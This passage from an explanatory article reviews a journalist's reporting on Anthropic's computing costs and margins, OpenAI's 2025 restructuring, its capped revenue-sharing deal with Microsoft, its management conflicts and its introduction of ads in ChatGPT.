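Anthropic's computing costs grew more than planned in 2025, as Muppidi's January stories suggested. Dina puts compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, or about 159% of revenue, compared with the $6 billion and 140% in Aigazine's summaries. The ratio then improved quickly. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in about 69 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08, so computing took up 48% of revenue, the level forecast for 2028.

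The improvement partly reversed in the third quarter, when revenue fell to $1.72 per dollar of computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term deals. According to the filing, such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. The cost of the short-term capacity, together with $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

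The modest spending plans that Muppidi reported in November 2025 may have contributed to this. *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch*, by her colleague Stephanie Palazzolo, described a shortage of computers early in 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue had more than doubled in two months to $19 billion. A company that reserves little computing capacity looks efficient at first, but if demand exceeds its forecasts, it has to buy more at whatever price is available.

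Anthropic has since abandoned that restraint. Nolan reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Many of the contracts run seven to ten years, so the total isn't directly comparable with the earlier plan of under $80 billion over four years. But Anthropic had already spent about $26 billion on computing from the start of 2025 to September 2026, and Tully expects it to spend far more on its own chips and equipment. Cash flow could turn negative again in 2027 or 2028, and Anthropic warns in the filing that losses will continue.

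The published results can't confirm that gross margin was 40% or that compute margin reached 53% in 2025, because the compute and infrastructure figure includes training as well as serving customers. They do show that Anthropic's compute margin was at least 52% in the second quarter of 2026, since that share of revenue would have been left even if the company had spent its entire computing budget on paying customers.

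Comparisons with OpenAI are harder still, because the two companies may count revenue differently. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic reports these sales gross, while some competitors report them net. If a customer pays $100, the marketplace keeps $20 and computing costs $40, then computing takes 40% of gross revenue ($100) but 50% of net revenue ($80). Anthropic's lead in server efficiency could therefore be smaller than it appears from the reported figures.

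## OpenAI's ownership, its Microsoft contract and its management

OpenAI plans to spend more than it earns for years, so it depends on outside investors. In October 2025 it adopted a legal structure that suits them better. In "What the OpenAI Restructuring Means", Muppidi and Aaron Holmes of The Information wrote that the change would allow OpenAI to go public one day and raise tens of billions of dollars, and that it had turned backers' investments into ordinary shares. They said a nonprofit board would still "effectively" control the company.

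### The October 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most work at least as well as people, would benefit everyone. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

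On 28 October 2025, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Such a rise would value the company at more than $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

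The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of an AI model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. One requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security.

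Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group that had campaigned against the plan, compares the result with the old structure and with OpenAI's first proposal:

| | 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full management control | None | Appoints directors and has a veto on safety |
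| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

OpenAI mainly argues that the nonprofit now gains whenever the business does. Taylor (2025), the board chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control" and would have large resources before AGI arrives. The nonprofit would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

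In *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, a podcast for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) had discussed an earlier version of the plan with a supporter of flexibility and a critic. Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, explained why a nonprofit struggles to compete. Most investments in startups fail, so investors want very large gains from the few that succeed. Talented employees, who could work elsewhere, want shares that might become valuable.

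Hedley, who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's open letter, objected that a nonprofit must put its mission first, and an attorney general can sue if it doesn't, whereas a public benefit corporation only has to balance its mission against profit. Only the corporation's shareholders can sue over that balance, and Hedley said no such company had ever been held to account for it.

The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks their conditions, which addresses part of this objection. Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It regretted the loss of the profit caps and the nonprofit's authority over AGI. It also warned that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed when caution might serve the public better.

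The strongest reason to doubt OpenAI's claim that the nonprofit is in control is that the two boards overlap. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. If the Foundation wanted to replace the company's directors for neglecting the mission, most of its own directors would be voting on whether to remove themselves.

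Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but without the Foundation they can remove no more than a third of the board in a year. At the October 2025 stakes, and with one vote per share, they would need Microsoft's support to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes, because shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held only 47%.

But the old structure was weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, then backed down when employees and partners revolted. Weiss argued that Altman and the investors would hold some control whatever the legal documents said. If so, the nonprofit lost less real power in 2025 than the table suggests. But the safety committee probably could not hold back a very profitable model either.

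Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins and lost in May 2026. An advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The ruling therefore did not settle whether Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had violated a charitable trust, which was one of the questions in the case, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

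In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission but said a public listing "may be a while", according to Mawson (2026) in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*. The filing was a step toward the listing that Muppidi and Holmes had said the restructuring would allow.

### The $97 billion saving

On 11 May 2026, Muppidi and Holmes reported in The Information that a new deal with Microsoft would save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. OpenAI had agreed to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which could have come to $135 billion if OpenAI met its long-term targets. The new deal capped the total at $38 billion. Their source for the cap was one unnamed person with knowledge of the arrangement, according to MT Newswires' *OpenAI Poised for $97 Billion in Savings Through 2030* (2026).

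Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) had confirmed part of this two weeks earlier, on 27 April, when they published the same list of terms. OpenAI would keep paying a revenue share through 2030 "at the same percentage but subject to a total cap". Neither company gave the percentage or the size of the cap. Palyekar (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion* that Reuters could not immediately verify the $38 billion figure and that neither company immediately responded to its questions about it.

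The $135 billion figure fits OpenAI's own forecasts. The February 2026 forecast comes to roughly $680 billion in revenue from 2026 through 2030, and 20% of that is $136 billion. The saving is therefore probably the February forecast multiplied by 20%, minus the cap, and it depends heavily on how much OpenAI actually earns:

| Revenue, 2026–2030 | 20% share without a cap | Payment with the cap | Saving |
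|---|---|---|---|
| $190 billion | $38 billion | $38 billion | None |
| $400 billion | $80 billion | $38 billion | $42 billion |
| $675 billion | $135 billion | $38 billion | $97 billion |

The table assumes that payments count toward the cap from the start of 2026. The headline, "OpenAI to Save $97 Billion", is more definite than the story's opening, which says the old agreement "could have amounted to that much".

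The saving also comes late. MT Newswires reports that OpenAI would probably reach the cap in 2028 if it met its targets. In the February forecast, revenue for 2026 and 2027 totals about $92 billion, which is $98 billion short of the $190 billion at which OpenAI would reach the cap. Under the higher forecast reported in December 2026, it would reach the cap in the first half of 2028. Until then OpenAI pays the same 20% as before, so the cap doesn't reduce its cash burn in 2026 and 2027. Mawson was therefore still correct in June 2026 to list Microsoft's fifth of revenue among OpenAI's burdens.

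OpenAI had already expected to pay Microsoft less. While the companies were negotiating an earlier set of terms, Muppidi, Holmes and Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had projected the share of revenue it gives commercial partners would fall from just under 20% to about 8% by the end of the decade, letting it keep over $50 billion more. That saving overlaps with the $97 billion, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

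Compared with OpenAI's earlier plan to pay a lower percentage, the cap saves much less than $97 billion. On the September 2025 forecast of about $535 billion in revenue from 2026 through 2030, a 20% share would have cost OpenAI about $107 billion, and the planned reduction would have cut that to about $57 billion. A $38 billion cap saves only about $19 billion more. This comparison is rough, and the saving would be larger on the February forecast. However, OpenAI had only projected the lower percentage, while the cap was agreed. The April announcements left the percentage unchanged.

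In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. Directions on Microsoft (2026) points out that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI. Under the old terms, a declaration of AGI might have ended those payments before Microsoft received the full $135 billion. As a large shareholder, Microsoft also benefits from some of the money OpenAI keeps.

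But Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through other cloud companies.

The cap covers only the revenue share. OpenAI also rents computers from Microsoft, and these bills can be much larger. According to the audited accounts described by Where's Your Ed At, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, about four times as much as 20% of its revenue that year.

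### Management and ChatGPT's users

In December 2025, Palazzolo, Muppidi and Amir Efrati published "How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT" in The Information. One employee told them each big upgrade to the underlying AI had brought a surge in use in earlier years. ChatGPT kept gaining users during 2025, but several employees said most users didn't seem to care that it had become more intelligent. It could now do in-depth research and difficult calculations, which few people seemed to need.

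This suggests a mismatch between what OpenAI's researchers were improving and what most customers wanted. It is weaker evidence that poor organization caused the problem, because people who mainly want quick answers may have little use for a more intelligent chatbot however well its developer is run, and competition was also growing.

On 1 December, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. This delayed work on advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Two weeks later OpenAI released a new image model, which Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) describes as part of the company's race with Google.

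The new priorities also caused conflicts. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that teams working on Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's video and image generators, felt neglected because managers considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. These accounts also come from unnamed people, and staff whose projects lost resources may judge the strategy harshly. Still, the accounts support the December story's broader point that OpenAI's teams were competing over what to build.

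### Advertising in ChatGPT

On 24 December 2025, Muppidi and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI employees were discussing how advertising in ChatGPT might work. The most contentious idea was to have AI models give sponsored information preferential treatment in answers. *OpenAI Said to Explore Advertising in ChatGPT as Monetization Pressures Mount* (Sun, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for beauty recommendations and might see a mascara sponsored by Sephora, a cosmetics chain. Mockups also showed sponsored results in a sidebar. In another version, ads appeared only later in a conversation. A user planning a trip to Barcelona would first see an ordinary itinerary, then sponsored tours after clicking on the Sagrada Família.

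Sherwood News' *OpenAI has started mocking up what ads in ChatGPT could look like* adds that OpenAI was considering using people's chat histories to choose ads. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that the company was exploring ads and said "any approach would be designed to respect" users' trust in ChatGPT. Sun reports that OpenAI planned to use separate AI systems to select ads, without altering ChatGPT's main model.

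According to the story, OpenAI had also projected early in 2025 that annual revenue from each nonpaying user would be $2 in 2026 and rise to $15 by the end of the decade, for a total of around $110 billion through 2030. It expected a gross margin of 80% to 85% on these products. OpenAI had nearly 900 million weekly users, about 5% of whom paid, so $2 from each of the others comes to roughly $1.7 billion a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent more than twice that, roughly $4 billion, on running models for free users in 2025. The projected margin must therefore either be a goal for later years or exclude much of the cost of serving those users.

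Another reason for doubt was that only 2.1% of ChatGPT queries in June 2025 concerned products people could buy, according to OpenAI's data. Five advertising and marketing executives also told The Information that OpenAI had shared little with them about its plans.

On 16 January 2026, less than seven weeks after Altman's memo delayed the work, OpenAI announced ad tests for American users of free ChatGPT and the $8 Go plan, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026). Later that month, Catherine Perloff and Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI was offering ads to dozens of advertisers and asking each to commit less than $1 million. It charged for views, whereas Google and Amazon typically charge for clicks on search ads. The ads were due to start in early February, and Digiday's *‘Being very careful’* reports that OpenAI moved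 the first ones from 6 to 9 February.

The ads OpenAI launched were more cautious than the most contentious proposal. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, they are clearly labeled, appear separately from the answers and do not influence them. OpenAI does not show them in chats about health or politics, and it does not share conversations with advertisers.

OpenAI did adopt personalization, which users can turn off. The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses* had pointed out that Altman once called answers shaped by advertising a dystopian future, especially if they drew on earlier private conversations. The ads that launched don't shape ChatGPT's answers, but they can draw on a user's chat history.

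OpenAI has since opened the business to more advertisers. In January, Perloff and Muppidi reported that it was working on a way for companies to buy ads themselves. Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT* describes the resulting ads manager and a backlog of companies waiting for approval. In *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an OpenAI advertising executive explains that outside advertising firms can bring budgets and bids, but OpenAI decides which ads appear.

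### Interviews and views on AI risk

Muppidi has no known public position on how governments should regulate AI or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The opinions in her columns are about business, such as how OpenAI might pay for its data centers.

Muppidi spoke for about 40 minutes on Tech Policy Podcast's *OpenAI's Tumultuous Corporate Reboot*, released on 22 October 2025, six days before the restructuring closed. According to the episode summary, she discussed OpenAI's effort to overhaul its structure and the "resulting power struggle over the company's future". That struggle was partly about safety, since critics feared that shareholders' interests would override the mission, but the summary does not include her view on it.

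In April 2026 she appeared on TITV, The Information's video program, to discuss OpenAI's shift toward the ChatGPT Go plan. Her colleague Rocket Drew covered Musk's testimony against OpenAI in the same episode.
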